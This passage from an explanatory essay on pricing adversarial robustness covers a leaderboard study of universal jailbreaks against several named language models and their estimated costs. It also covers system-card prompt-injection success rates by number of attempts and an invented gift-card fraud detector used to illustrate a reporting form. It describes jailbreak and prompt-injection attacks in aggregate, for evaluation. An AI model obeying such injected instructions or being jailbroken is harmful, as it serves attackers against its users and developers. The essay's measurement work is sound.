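The bound is also compatible with many successful methods. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 random combinations from more than 100 million. If none of the 1,000 works and the draws are independent, up to 0.3% of all combinations, or more than 300,000, could still work. The combinations share 67 building blocks, so the draws are probably less informative than independent ones, which would make the true limit higher.

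A skilled attacker does much better than a random search. Of 500 combinations chosen by an expert, 77% were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random combinations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's choices also failed to produce a universal jailbreak for the other two models, which is better evidence of their robustness than the random search alone. But Timm and colleagues deliberately left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, so the caps don't apply to attackers who use such methods.

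The scoring may also make some models look harder to break than they are. In a check of 600 responses, the automated scorer missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified. If it missed successes at that rate throughout, a method would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. Missed successes probably don't explain the caps for Claude and GPT, since people found no successes among 200 responses from earlier versions of those models.

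### How the settings change the price

Timm and colleagues recalculated the costs with other settings. The next table shows the median cost over the five domains for different numbers of requests in the screening.

| Requests in the screening | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $925 | $3,300 | >$14,200 |
| 3 | $122 | $285 | >$14,000 |
| 8 | $164 | $393 | >$14,200 |
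| 30 | $323 | $979 | >$14,200 |

The ranking of the models is the same in every row, but the cost of attacking Gemini changes by a factor of more than ten. The cost also depends on how strict the full test is. Timm and colleagues tried versions with 21 to 441 requests, and the cost rose roughly in proportion to the number of requests. The leaderboard is therefore better at ranking models than at predicting an attacker's costs.

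Changing the definition of cost can even reverse a ranking. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the price of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain and calls this the model's weakest domain. This is the total spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For an attacker who needs only one, the price is $206 with screening and $954 without, and on both measures cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four breakable domains. The $24 average would suit an attacker who wants many jailbreaks, but most attackers need only one.

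In a break-even calculation, these prices are all fixed costs, because using a universal jailbreak on another request costs very little. They apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and one who had to build it would pay more. The gain is harder to estimate than the cost, because someone who wants to build a weapon may not be looking for a profit. A price of $14,200 might deter a petty criminal but would hardly matter to a well-funded group.

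### Success by number of attempts

A second kind of curve plots accuracy against the number of steps or queries in an attack, at a fixed budget. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) included such curves in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, alongside the usual curves of accuracy against budget. They tested 16 image classifiers with 15 attacks and found that the ranking of two defences could depend on how long the attack ran. A model that fails after 100 steps is more resistant than one that fails after 10, although both reach an accuracy of zero. The difference matters to an attacker who pays for each query or risks losing an account.

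Language model developers sometimes publish similar figures in their system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave success rates for prompt injection by number of attempts. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

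The single-attempt rate is a poor guide to success over many attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed 86% of the time within ten attempts. The actual rate was lower even after 200, presumably because some targets were easy and others very hard. Still, treating 17.8% as the final result would greatly underestimate what a persistent attacker can do. Even assuming independent attempts, the 200 failures in the coding environment are consistent with a success rate of up to 1.5%.

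A more recent card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, summarises the results as comparisons. The model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, and Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This helps a customer choose between the two models. To work out whether an attack would be profitable, the customer would also need the success rate after each number of attempts, the price of an attempt, and how long the testers searched.

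### A reporting form

The form below lists what a reader needs to check a result or adapt it to a different attacker. It is filled in for the invented gift-card detector.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker's options | Make a purchase undisguised, disguise it, or not make it. The thief knows in advance whether a disguise will work. The detector blocks every purchase it flags, without human review. |
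| Gain | $50 to $90 from reselling a card; best guess $70. |
| Costs | $20 for a new account per disguised purchase, plus the listed price of each change. No fixed cost, on the assumption that the thief already has the tools. |
| Break-even cost of the disguise | $30 to $70; best guess $50. |
| Attack share | Fraudulent purchases make up 1% of all purchases. The thief disguises 34% to 66% of them, so the attack share is 0.34% to 0.66%. |
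| Denominators | Catch rates are shares of all 1,000 fraudulent purchases. At $50, the thief disguises 500 and succeeds with all of them: 100% of attacked purchases, 56% of the 900 originally caught, 50% of all 1,000. |
| Inputs already wrong | The detector misses 100 purchases without any disguise. These count as errors at every budget and as zero cost. |
| Accuracy on honest purchases | 98%, reported separately. |
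| Attacks run | A fast search on all 900 purchases originally caught, then an exact search on the 460 with recorded costs between $30 and $100. The search stopped at $150, with 60 purchases still unbroken. |
| Shape of the curve | Gradual: the drop takes up about 0.56 of the range from $0 to $150. |
| Result over the break-even range | 40% caught at the best guess; 24% to 56% over the range; 21% to 59% with sampling error. |
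| Fixed-budget result | 10% caught if the thief will spend up to $100 on any disguise. |

The full curve goes with it:

| Most the thief will spend on a disguise | $0 | $10 | $20 | $30 | $40 | $50 | $60 | $70 | $100 | $150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases caught | 90% | 76% | 65% | 56% | 48% | 40% | 32% | 24% | 10% | 6% |

A report should list accuracy on honest purchases separately because a combined figure would hide the effect of the attack. If 1% of purchases are fraudulent, allowing a thief who previously disguised nothing to spend $50 on each disguise cuts the share of fraud caught from 90% to 40%, but lowers overall accuracy only from 97.9% to 97.4%.

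The fixed-budget result uses a budget of $100, the card's face value, because no thief would pay more than that for the card. Readers who distrust the resale price estimate can use this result, which is a quarter of the main one. The exact search covers only the purchases where the fast search's mistakes could most easily change the reported range.

A reader can also use the curve to update the result when prices change. If gift-card sites tightened their checks and the resale price fell to $40, the thief would have $20 left for the disguise, and the detector would catch 65% of fraudulent purchases. If accounts became free while the resale price stayed at $70, the thief could spend all $70 on the disguise, and the detector would catch 24%.
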